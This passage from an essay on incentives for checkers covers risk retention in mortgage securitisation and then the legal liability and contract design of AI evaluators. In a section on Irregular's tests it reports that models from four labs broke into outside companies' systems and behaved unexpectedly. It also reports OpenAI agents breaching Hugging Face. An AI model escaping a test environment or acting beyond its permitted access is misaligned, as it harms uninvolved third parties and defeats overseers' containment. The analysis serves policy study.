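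The first-loss slice fails only if the sponsor is very pessimistic, since it still works when the sponsor puts the chance of a downturn below 75%. A thinner slice fails much more easily. If the sponsor kept only the riskiest $1m, even ordinary losses would wipe it out, and the sponsor would never check. If it kept the riskiest $15m, the checks would save it $4m in a downturn, so it would have a strong incentive to make them.

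Fender and Mitchell therefore doubted that one percentage could suit every kind of loan. They suggested that regulators could instead make sellers disclose what they had kept and whether they had hedged it, and let investors decide whether that was enough. But they warn, in the working paper that sets out the full model, that sellers who choose both the size and the form of their stake may do little screening. The American rule compromises by fixing the minimum size and leaving the form to the sponsor.

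*Skin in the Game and Moral Hazard* also finds that sellers make too little effort without regulation. Its model supports either a menu of first-loss stakes or a single stake, which can be smaller where market prices reveal more about the loans. A uniform 5% requirement offers no menu and does not vary with how much prices reveal.

### Paying the seller later

Another weakness of first-loss slices is that they earn high interest to compensate for the risk, so if most defaults come late, the seller holding one may already have recovered much of its money. This suggests that when the seller gets paid matters, as well as how much of the risk it keeps.

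Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2012), in *Optimal securitization with moral hazard*, study a lender with limited assets when investors can't see how carefully it screens borrowers. In their model, the main incentive is the timing of payment. Under the best contract in the 2009 draft, investors pay the lender once, after a waiting period, and can make the payment depend on defaults. The wait can be short, so the lender needn't keep a stake until the last mortgage is repaid. Selling the loans as a bundle also helps, because investors learn about the lender's effort faster from many loans than from one.

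A simplified version shows how cheap this could be. Suppose a seller pools 2,000 of the $200,000 mortgages, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting within three years if the seller checked the borrower and a 12% chance if it didn't. The checks cost $600,000. The buyer holds back part of the price and pays it only if no more than 220 loans default. If defaults are independent, a careful seller collects the money 94% of the time and a careless one 9%. Holding back about $710,000, less than 0.2% of the $400m pool, is then enough to make checking worthwhile. With four separate pools of 500 loans, the buyer would have to hold back about $1.14m in total, because the number of defaults in a smaller pool is weaker evidence of whether the seller checked.

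In a downturn, even careful sellers would exceed 220 defaults, so the buyer would do better to base the limit on how other lenders' loans performed over the same three years.

### Stakes that sponsors chose

Before the rules, sponsors could decide how much risk to keep. *Design of Financial Securities* (Begley and Purnanandam, 2016) examined 234 deals from 2001–02 and 2005, backed by about 500,000 home loans. On average, the first-loss slice that sponsors didn't offer to the public was 1.25% of the deal. The paper predicted how many borrowers would fall more than 90 days behind, based on their credit scores, other visible loan features and the state of the economy, then compared the prediction with what had happened by 2011.

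After this adjustment, pools with an above-median first-loss slice had a delinquency rate 1.8 percentage points lower than the other pools. The average delinquency rate was 28%. The difference was concentrated in pools with many loans for which nobody had verified the borrower's income or assets. It was also larger where the sponsor had made most of the loans itself and so knew more about them than buyers did. Investors paid more for securities with the same credit rating if the sponsor's slice was larger.

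These results fit signalling better than they fit more careful screening. A sponsor that knows its loans are good can keep more of the risk to convince buyers, while one that knows its loans are bad would find this too expensive. Buyers can then use the stake to judge the loans, but the stake doesn't make the loans any better, and forcing every sponsor to keep the same share would remove the signal. Larger stakes also didn't stop standards from falling across the market. The average slice rose from 0.74% in the earlier deals to 1.71% in the 2005 ones, while lenders were asking fewer borrowers for proof of income.

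Demiroglu and James (2012), in *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?*, looked at ownership instead and found significantly lower default rates when the firm that made the loans was affiliated with the sponsor or with the company that collected the payments. But an affiliated sponsor also knows more about the loans, so it may have picked better ones even if nobody checked borrowers more carefully.

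In commercial mortgages, an outside specialist called a B-piece buyer usually takes the first-loss slice. It studies the loans before bidding and can ask the sponsor to remove some from the pool, so it is the closest thing this market has to a checker with its own money at stake. Before the crisis, it could sell the slice immediately.

Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, studied B-piece buyers that quietly sold their first-loss slices to collateralised debt obligations. The more of the slice they sold, the more likely the safer tranches were to eventually default. Sales to affiliated funds within twelve months of the deal accounted for the whole effect.

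The same result could appear if these buyers had sold the slices they already knew to be bad. To address this, Ashcraft and colleagues used differences in how easily each buyer could get money from these funds. A buyer with easy access could sell more whatever the quality of the loans, and the result held. This is the best evidence that checkers become less careful when they no longer have a stake, because the comparison depends less on what the buyer knew about the loans.

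### What changed when 5% became compulsory

Furfine used the exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to test the rule's effect. He collected 62,155 commercial mortgages securitised between January 2014 and March 2018. The two companies and similar agencies had guaranteed 49,319 of them, which were exempt. Of the other 12,836, only the 3,036 that sponsors securitised after 24 December 2016 were subject to the rule. He then measured how much more the terms of the non-guaranteed loans changed after that date than those of the guaranteed loans.

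Interest rates on those loans rose by 0.47 percentage points relative to the exempt ones. Loan size fell by 3.6 percentage points as a share of the property's value, and borrowers' income rose by an amount equal to about 26% of their annual loan payments. The interest rate estimate depends heavily on the method. It is 0.15 points before adjustments and rises as Furfine accounts for market conditions, loan type and uncertainty about when a sponsor would securitise the loan.

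Loans can become safer on average without closer checks on borrowers if lenders stop making the riskiest ones. Suppose a lender makes ninety loans each worth 65% of the property's value and ten each worth 80%. If it stops making the ten, the average falls from 66.5% to 65%. Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025), in *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, review studies of the American rule and conclude that it both improved the loans behind commercial mortgage securities and reduced the volume of those securities. Some of the improvement could therefore come from sponsors no longer securitising riskier loans.

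Two of Furfine's other results suggest more careful lending. Among loans on blocks of flats, only those made by sponsors, the firms legally required to keep the 5%, became smaller relative to the property's value. Loans under the rule were 4.8 percentage points less likely to be in trouble by June 2018 than similar-looking loans outside it. If visible terms don't explain the difference, lenders may have learned something about borrowers that isn't in the records.

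But the figure for troubled loans is weak evidence. The newest loans were only months old, and just 4.6% of the sample was in trouble. About four-fifths of those borrowers were still paying on time and were only on a watchlist. Sponsors also hurried to beat the deadline, and the typical time between making a non-guaranteed loan and securitising it fell from three and a half months to just over two. If they hurried their weakest loans through, the loans that followed would look better by comparison. The published version, Furfine (2020), still concludes that the rule made loans safer in both visible and hidden ways.

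The rule also meant that investors could no longer identify a sponsor with unusually good loans by the larger stake it kept. Flynn and colleagues examined 206 commercial mortgage deals from January 2017 to September 2018 and found that every sponsor whose figures they could obtain had kept the legal minimum.

Sponsors may have started to signal the quality of their loans through the form of the stake they keep. Flynn and colleagues argue that sponsors with better loans choose a pure first-loss slice because they expect fewer losses. In the 98 deals with such a slice, investors accepted interest rates 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points lower than in the other deals, where the average margin over the benchmark rate was about 1.3 points. For securities rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade category, the difference was 0.6 to 1 point.

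Closer checking of loans could also explain the lower rates. In practice, sponsors sell the first-loss slice to B-piece buyers, who now have to pay at least 5% of the deal's value for it and hold it for five years. That gives them much more reason to reject bad loans than when they could buy a thin slice and sell it the next day. The published version, *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank* (Flynn, Ghent and colleagues, 2020), also finds that sellers in this market had little private information after the crisis. If so, they had little to signal, and there was less of a problem for the rule to solve.

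### Care after the sale

A stake can also affect how a troubled loan is handled. *Conflicts of Interest and Securitization* examined 357 commercial mortgage deals with more than 46,000 loans. It found that conflicts of interest eased when the special servicer, the firm that handles late payments and defaults, owned the first-loss slice. A servicer that owns the slice loses money if it sells a property too cheaply, while one that only collects fees may not.

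*The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* compared similar loans that the same lender securitised at the same time, some in deals where the lender kept a stake and some in deals where it didn't. It reports strong evidence that lenders were less prone to moral hazard when they kept a stake. This method comes closer to isolating the effect of lenders' effort than comparing different lenders would, but lenders may still have put their better loans in the deals where they kept a stake.

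However, a large stake can give its holder a reason to delay bad news. Broxterman and colleagues studied securities backed by short-term loans on commercial property that owners were renovating or trying to fill with tenants, a market of more than $100bn. Sponsors kept an average of about 18% of each deal, including all of the first-loss slice. If too many loans go bad, the deal's rules divert cash from the sponsor's stake to the safer tranches.

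Sponsors often avoided this by buying troubled loans out of the pool at full price. Suppose a $10m loan is now worth $7m. If the sponsor pays the pool $10m for it, investors lose nothing and the pool's record shows no loss, but the sponsor takes the $3m loss itself. Sponsors that also controlled the firms handling the loans bought out more loans, changed the terms of more loans and reported fewer defaults.

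The buyouts have protected investors so far, and in that sense retention has worked. But investors who look only at the pool will think the loans are performing better than they are, and the protection will last only as long as sponsors can afford the buyouts. A checker with a large stake might do the same, paying to repair a fault so that nobody learns it missed one.

### Hedges, borrowed money and costs

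Fender and Mitchell report that sellers had traditionally kept the first-loss slice, but before the crisis they increasingly sold or hedged it, which weakened their reason to be careful. A ban on selling or hedging the slice needs a way to detect breaches, because other investors couldn't see the sales that Ashcraft and colleagues studied.

The American ban still lets sponsors hedge against changes in interest rates and against losses on a broad market index. This probably improves the incentive. Like Holmström's repairman, a sponsor shouldn't have to bear bad luck that isn't evidence of how well it did its work. Hedging against a general slump removes some of that luck but leaves the sponsor exposed to its own bad loans.

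Sponsors can also borrow to pay for part of what they keep, as they do in the market that Broxterman and colleagues describe. If a sponsor put $1m of its own money into a $5m slice and borrowed the rest against the slice alone, it could lose only $1m, and the lender would bear any further loss, up to $4m. American rules therefore allow a sponsor to borrow against its compulsory 5% only if the lender can also claim the sponsor's other assets. This doesn't help much when the sponsor has few other assets, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

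Borrowers pay for some of this. An increase of 0.47 percentage points would add about $39,000 a year to the cost of an $8.35m mortgage, the median non-guaranteed loan in Furfine's sample. Borrowers who can't get a loan on the new terms may go to a bank that keeps its loans, and their risk would then stay in the financial system.

Sponsors disagree on the cheapest way to comply. Of the deals Furfine could classify, 24 used a first-loss slice, 23 used a vertical slice and 16 used both. In the first quarter of 2026, six of ten multi-borrower commercial mortgage deals used both, according to CRE Daily's *CMBS Conduit Leaders Shift Risk-Retention Market* (2026).

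The economist Paul Willen, whom Furfine cites, thinks compulsory retention would have been the wrong lesson to draw from 2008. He argues that banks and other intermediaries helped make the crisis worse because they had kept too much exposure to property, and that forcing them to keep more would have added to their losses. This objection is strongest for vertical slices. In the example, a sponsor with a vertical slice loses $750,000 in a bad year, but has too little reason to spend $150,000 on checks that would have saved the pool $600,000.

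## When evaluators and auditors can be held liable

A court can make an AI evaluator pay for a loss if the evaluator owed a duty of care to the person who suffered it, even though the evaluator, unlike a firm that sells loans, has no share of the risk to keep. An evaluator nearly always owes this duty to its client. Whether it owes the duty to anyone else depends largely on the type of harm, because courts are much more willing to help people who are injured than people who only lose money.

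### What the client can recover

A developer that gets a careless evaluation can sue for breach of contract, but two common clauses affect how much the claim is worth. A liability cap limits the damages, often to the amount of the fee. In an indemnity, one side promises to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues.

Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 and carelessly misses a defect, and the developer then spends $20m withdrawing the model and compensating customers. If the contract caps damages at the fee, the developer gets back at most $300,000.

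A cap on the evaluator's liability doesn't limit claims by outsiders, because they never agreed to it. An indemnity from the developer doesn't block their lawsuits either, but it makes the developer pay for them. A full indemnity from a rich developer therefore removes outsiders' lawsuits from D, which in the earlier model was the loss an evaluator expects to bear when it misses a defect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't regard accountants as independent if the client has agreed to cover the cost of their negligence.

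Evaluators reasonably want both clauses, because it makes no sense to take on a $100m risk for $300,000. But an evaluator that gets both faces little legal risk.

### Outsiders who lose money

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer that was insolvent, and supplied 32 copies of its certificate. Stern used the certificate to borrow from a lender called Ultramares, then went bankrupt. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty to be careful. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that such a duty could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" for a single slip. The lender could still sue for fraud, and the court allowed a jury to infer fraud from extreme carelessness.

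Many American courts have since adopted a slightly wider rule from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The rule makes a professional who carelessly supplies false information liable only to the limited group he meant it for or knew his client would pass it to, and only if they relied on it in the kind of transaction he had in mind. If an evaluator knows that its report will go to three banks that are deciding whether to use a model, those banks may have a claim, but an investor who reads a summary in the system card probably doesn't.

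Section 552 extends liability to more people when someone has a public duty to provide the information, covering everyone the duty was meant to protect. Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, could therefore expose auditors to more claims than voluntary audits, though courts would first have to decide whom the legislature meant to protect.

California's Supreme Court adopted the limited-group rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors in a failed computer maker sued its auditor. The court thought it unfair that an auditor with a small share of the blame could owe the whole loss, and noted that investors can make their own enquiries. It also doubted that wider liability would improve audits. Auditors might instead avoid young industries, where many businesses fail and auditors get sued however careful they were, a description that also fits AI evaluation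 well.

English law is similar. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company had relied on audited accounts when it took over an electronics firm. The accounts showed a profit, but the firm had made a loss. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty, even though it already held some shares when it bought the rest. The law required the audit so that shareholders could jointly supervise the directors, and the buyer had used it for a different purpose. An evaluator could similarly argue that it wrote its report to help a developer decide whether to release a model, but a pension fund used it to choose shares.

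### Outsiders who are injured

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman who had bought shoes with *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval slipped on her kitchen floor and hurt herself. A California appeal court let her sue the publisher for approving the shoes carelessly, reasoning that buyers would take the seal to mean that someone with expertise had examined the product. The publisher could be liable for carelessness in approving the design or materials, but not for a defect in a single pair. That limit would seldom protect an AI evaluator, because every copy of a model has the same defects.

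Hanberry had seen the seal before she bought the shoes, but many people harmed by an AI model will never have heard of its evaluator. Their best argument in an American court probably comes from section 324A of the *Restatement*. It covers someone who agrees to provide a service to a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third persons. If he does the work carelessly, he is liable for their physical harm when his carelessness increased the risk, when he had taken over a duty that his client owed them, or when the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on his work.

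English courts have reached different results in cases against inspectors. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1996), a surveyor let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, but the House of Lords refused to make his employer pay for the cargo that sank with it. Ship owners and cargo owners already had insurance and a settled way of dividing such losses. People injured by AI models have no comparable arrangement, which makes their position closer to the passenger's.

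### The breast implants that TÜV approved

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received them by 2010, when French regulators stopped sales. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory repeatedly, but it announced its visits in advance and PIP hid the evidence. TÜV was a "notified body", a private organisation that a government authorises to assess products under EU law but that the manufacturer chooses and pays.

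PIP went bankrupt, so patients sought damages from TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

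French courts were harder on TÜV. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. The Paris appeal court then found TÜV negligent in 2021. French judges gave weight to the fact that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making, which TÜV would have discovered by checking PIP's purchases.

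The EU ruling gives checkers a reason to examine less, because a checker that sees fewer warning signs has fewer duties to investigate. New EU rules, also from 2017, partly address this by requiring a surprise visit at least every five years. An AI evaluator that agrees not to look at a developer's internal records might try the same defence as TÜV.

The case also shows that liability can be slow. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the implants left the market, and a penalty that distant gives a certifier little reason to worry during a factory visit. But the parties' finances are very different in AI. Patients pursued TÜV because the manufacturer had no money, whereas a leading AI developer usually has far more than its evaluator.

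### What an injured patient would have to prove

Suppose an evaluator tests a model's ability to help hackers and carelessly misses a weakness in its safeguards. After the model is released, a criminal uses the weakness to attack a hospital. The hospital's monitors fail, and a patient suffers brain damage. She sues the evaluator in an American court that follows section 324A.

She must first show that the evaluator undertook a service that it should have recognised as necessary to protect people like her. A contract to look for dangerous hacking abilities helps her case, but a contract to supply a few engineers to the developer's own team doesn't. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), California's Supreme Court rejected other breast-implant patients' claims against Dow Chemical, which had researched silicones for an implant maker, because the court considered the research too remote from the implants.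 Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to a stated version of the system and to stated uses and conditions. This would help a court tell what the evaluator had taken on, and help the evaluator avoid blame for anything else.

She must then show that one of the three situations in section 324A applies. The evaluator will argue that it didn't increase the risk, because the model would have been just as dangerous without any test, and that it added to the developer's own testing without taking over the developer's duties. Reliance is probably her best argument. If the developer cancelled its own tests or went ahead with the release because of the evaluator's report, she can argue that her injury resulted from that reliance. The developer's emails and its system card could therefore matter as much in court as the evaluator's report.

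Next she has to prove that the evaluator was careless. Expert witnesses will argue about what a competent evaluator would have done, which is hard to establish in a field with few accepted methods. AEF-1's minimum of twenty business days might help her if the evaluator took four.

Proving that the carelessness caused her injury could be harder still. In the earlier example, a quick check found 20% of defects and a careful one found 80%. If the careful check finds everything the quick one does, it would also have found 75% of the defects that the quick one missed. If there is also an 80% chance that the developer would have fixed this defect before release, and a 70% chance that the criminal couldn't have caused the injury with a different model, the chance that careful work would have prevented it is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 42%. She has to show that this chance is more than 50%, so she loses,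 even though each step was more likely than not.

If no other model could have helped the criminal, the chance rises to 60% and she wins. Evaluators of the most capable model therefore face more legal risk than evaluators of a model that many others can match.

The evaluator might also argue that the criminal alone was responsible. That argument often works when a crime was unexpected, but it is weak here because the evaluator's job was to look for ways criminals could use the model.

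Other people who lost something because of the same mistake would face different obstacles.

| Claimant | Loss | Likely basis for the claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Cost of withdrawing the model | Contract | The liability cap |
| A bank that received the report | Cost of replacing the model | Section 552 | Proving that the evaluator knew the bank would rely on it |
| An investor who read the system card | Fall in the developer's share price | Section 552 | The evaluator didn't write the report for investors |
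| The patient | Brain damage | Section 324A | Proving that careful work would have prevented it |
| The hospital | Lost income | No clear basis | Its loss is financial and it never received the report |

### What new AI laws change in court

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original version of California's SB 813 gave certified developers an affirmative defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the claimant's facts are true.

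The text the governor signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no such shield. If a developer's AI system causes harm, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* wrongly reports that the bill failed, when it passed without the shield.

A jury can therefore hear that the developer had an audit and decide how much weight to give it. The patient's lawyers can reply that the auditor had four days and never spoke to the staff. This gives developers a modest reason to hire a strict auditor, since a weak audit may embarrass them in front of a jury. Under the law, failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. The law doesn't protect auditors from lawsuits, but it also doesn't expressly forbid developers from indemnifying them.

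Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the verification covered that risk. It can't use the verification against the state's attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

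That last exception gives the verifier some power, because a developer that ignores its corrections will have a weaker defence later. But the defence may add little, since courts often let defendants present evidence of their precautions anyway. As in California, the law doesn't settle whether an injured person can sue the verifier. The state can withdraw the verifier's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the failure reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

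The proposed federal law goes much further in protecting verifiers. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) immune from claims over catastrophic risks that materialise in a model it assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in property damage.

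The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and usually couldn't demand the IVO's documents until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case. An IVO that had complied with its legal obligations couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

These terms have some strange results. If an IVO deliberately hid a defect and a cyberattack then destroyed $2bn of property without hurting anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO. The immunity also seems not to apply when the harm is smaller, so the patient in the example could sue an IVO for missing the defect, while the victims of an attack that killed a hundred people probably couldn't. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from an American law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency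 treatments. That law also sets up a programme to compensate people who are seriously injured, but the bill does not.

An IVO could still lose its licence. The bill bans it from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, and the government would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer hadn't made it. This gives IVOs a good reason to report defects, but also a reason to list every weakness that anyone could later complain about.

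The immunity doesn't cover the separate auditors who would check each year whether large developers follow their own safety policies. It is also unclear whether it covers a small specialist, such as a biologist, subcontracted by an IVO. If it doesn't, the specialist could be held liable even when the IVO is immune.

An injured person could still sue the model's developer under general state law, which the bill leaves in place. The developer usually has more money than the IVO.

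In the EU, Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance for their assessments, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. The article doesn't set a minimum amount or give victims a right to sue. The insurance pays only if the notified body is liable, which, as in Schmitt, still depends mostly on national law. Notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, but the Act doesn't require them to assess the general-purpose models that METR and similar organisations test.

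### The breaches during Irregular's tests

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests run with Irregular, an Israeli firm. In these cases the evaluator's own test had gone wrong and affected outsiders, which is different from missing a defect in somebody else's product.

Irregular says that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had the same cause and that it told all four developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers disclosed their incidents separately, with Google last. Anthropic's disclosure covered three incidents.

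Martin (2026) asked Irregular in early August whether other clients had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular replied that it was still investigating and couldn't give details. Google's incident became public the following month.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, accepted much of the blame. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he attributed the breaches to human error and time pressure. He said Irregular's staff had not isolated the test systems as intended, and that the models hadn't defeated the safeguards. But The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that he also thought the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Anthropic called the cause a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which could place some responsibility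 on either company.

A hacked company would have a simpler case against Irregular than the patient had against her evaluator. It wouldn't need to show that Irregular had promised to protect anyone, because people who run a dangerous test generally have to take reasonable care not to harm outsiders. Lahav's public explanation would help it prove carelessness, and the mistake led directly to the breach. Its main difficulty would be that the costs of investigating the break-in and securing its systems again are financial losses, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for those based on negligence alone.

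Press reports mention no lawsuit against Irregular, possibly because the losses were small or the companies settled privately. The nearest case concerns a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. LASST accuses OpenAI of switching off safeguards and supervising the agents poorly, and says it has the right to sue because it spent staff time and money dealing with the incident. Hugging Face isn't part of the lawsuit.

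The LASST case could show whether a developer is legally responsible for what its model does in a test. If courts decide that it is, developers will probably write contracts that make evaluators pay when their mistakes let a model escape the test environment. Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80m, so it could pay for a modest breach but not a disaster.

The slow disclosures point to a risk of relying too heavily on lawsuits. A company that expects a claim has a reason to publish as little as possible about what went wrong, but Irregular's other clients needed that information to check their own tests. Aviation investigators deal with this problem by studying accidents separately from the courts that decide who pays, but nothing similar exists for AI tests.

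### Whether liability improves the work

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies. It reduced what investors had to allege at the start of a case and removed an exemption that had protected agencies when companies quoted their ratings in the official documents for selling securities. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no sign that they became more accurate. After the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and warned more often of defaults that didn't happen, and their downgrades were less informative to investors.

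The changes were stronger in industries where Fitch, the third agency, had a small market share and the two older agencies had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov and colleagues take this as a sign that the agencies were protecting themselves. But the Act changed many rules at once and the agencies had just been through a humiliating crisis, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the threat of lawsuits from the effects of the other rule changes and the embarrassment.

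In 1995 the US Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors and limited the share of the damages that many auditors would have to pay. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found that, among companies that went bankrupt, auditors were less likely to have warned of the danger after the change than before it. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to issue such warnings about struggling clients in states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily.

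Liability therefore seems to affect what checkers write, but it's much less clear that it makes them check more carefully. A checker that is afraid of lawsuits may add a warning instead of doing a more careful evaluation. The warning takes an auditor only a paragraph, while the careful evaluation in the earlier example cost an extra $200,000.

Suppose a careful evaluator examines 100 models, five of which have a serious defect. It finds four of the defective models and warns only about those. If fear of lawsuits then leads it to put the same warning on half of the 95 sound models, only about 8% of its warnings will point to a real defect. Developers and officials will learn to ignore the warnings, including the four correct ones.

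A careful evaluator isn't liable for negligence even if it misses something, so in theory negligence law shouldn't encourage excessive warnings. That holds only if a court can recognise careful work, and AI evaluators have few agreed standards to point to. A cautious evaluator may therefore add warnings in case a jury disagrees with its methods. Clear minimum standards would reduce the problem, though they might also discourage open-ended searches.

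Some checkers will stop working if they can be held liable. When Dodd-Frank removed the rating agencies' exemption in July 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents. Federal rules required the documents for many asset-backed securities to include those ratings, so issuers couldn't sell these securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement within days and later extended the suspension indefinitely, so the new liability had little chance to affect those deals.

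The few organisations that can test the most advanced AI models might have similar power if a law made their work compulsory. Small ones might leave the field. A firm can raise its fees to cover the risk of lawsuits, but a non-profit that charges no fees can't, and the legal costs of even a successful defence could use up a year's donations.

### Developers that blame the evaluator

Adding the evaluator to a lawsuit can also leave the victim with less money. Suppose the patient's damages are $10m and a jury assigns 60% of the blame to the developer and 40% to the evaluator, which has only $2m. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she receives $6m from the developer and $2m from the evaluator, instead of the $10m she would have received if the developer had been liable for the full amount.

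The developer in this example saves $4m because it hired an evaluator it could blame. It may prefer a small evaluator that accepts the blame in its contract to a large one that insists on better access. Many states have rules that reduce this effect. In California, a defendant may have to cover what the other defendants can't pay for medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering.

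The best argument for the immunity in the FRONTIER Act is that victims who can't sue the independent verification organization (IVO) have more reason to pursue the developer, which controls the model and can afford better precautions. But some states let juries assign part of the blame to a party that nobody can sue, and victims would recover nothing for that part. An immunity law could prevent this by making the developer liable for the IVO's share.

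Immunity for deliberate deception is much harder to defend. Evaluators don't need it to do honest work, since they can avoid deception claims by telling the truth. Lawmakers could let victims sue over knowing or reckless falsehoods, including those that cause only property damage, without exposing evaluators to a lawsuit every time they miss something.

### Protecting people who look for faults

Evaluators can also face legal threats for finding defects, since developers' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbour to protect independent testers who act in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and compare it with protections for software security researchers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security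 research.

This safe harbour against developers' lawsuits encourages evaluators to report defects, whereas immunity from injured people's claims removes one of their reasons to report. In the earlier model, evaluators report a defect only if they would lose at least as much by hiding it (D) as by reporting it (B). A developer's threat to sue over a critical finding adds to B, while an injured person's right to sue over a hidden defect adds to D.

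Outside researchers are useful partly because there are so many of them. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than developers employ or hire to do so, and these people have more varied backgrounds. Most have no legal department, so even a weak legal threat can stop them.

Developers reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after being caught, and that an honest researcher could publish a method that others use before anyone can fix the flaw. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions. Bommasani and colleagues call for rules on which systems people may test and how much notice they must give before publishing. They also want a way to inform other affected companies, since a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

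The Irregular breaches suggest another condition for a safe harbour. A researcher who tests a model through her own account mainly puts herself and the developer at risk, but someone who gives a model hacking tasks can harm companies that know nothing about the test. A safe harbour could stop the developer from suing over the research but still let those companies sue if the tester isolated the test carelessly. That would give testers a legal reason to check the isolation before they start, without giving them one to keep quiet about what they find.

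## Ways to make AI evaluators share the loss

A contract can put an evaluator's money at risk from the day work starts, whereas lawsuits penalize careless evaluators late, if at all. The simplest way to create that risk is to delay paying part of the evaluator's fee.

### Holding back $300,000 of a $1m fee

Suppose an evaluator charges $1m to test a model before release. The developer pays it $700,000 and puts the other $300,000 in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it for three years. The evaluator forfeits that money if a defect it missed does serious harm during that time.

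In the earlier example, a missed defect did $100m of harm, so the $300,000 this evaluator has at stake is only 0.3% of the harm. Careful work cost an extra $200,000 and prevented an avoidable miss in 3% of jobs, so it saves this evaluator an average of $9,000 per job. Even an evaluator that lost no business by reporting defects would need $6.67m at stake, nearly seven times its fee, for careful work to pay for itself. The wait also costs the evaluator money, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, $300,000 received in three years is worth about $225,000 today, unless the account earns interest.

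An evaluator has more at stake if one failure can cost it everything it has in escrow. If it does ten such jobs a year, it will have $9m in escrow after three years. Careful work then saves it about $270,000 per job, or $240,000 after allowing for the $1m of business it might lose by reporting a defect, which is still more than the care costs. But few evaluators would sign such a contract, because even a careful one misses a defect in 1% of jobs, and so has a 26% chance of missing at least one over thirty jobs and losing the whole sum.

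The same $300,000 deters skipped work much better if the evaluator forfeits it when its work fails a re-check. If a second team always spots skipped work, it has to re-check two-thirds of jobs to make skipping unprofitable, or a fifth if the escrow account holds the whole fee. Re-checks can also finish within weeks, so the evaluator gets its money sooner.

### Six ways to put money at risk

| Arrangement | Who puts up the money? | What triggers payment? | Who decides? | How does it fail? |
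|---|---|---|---|---|
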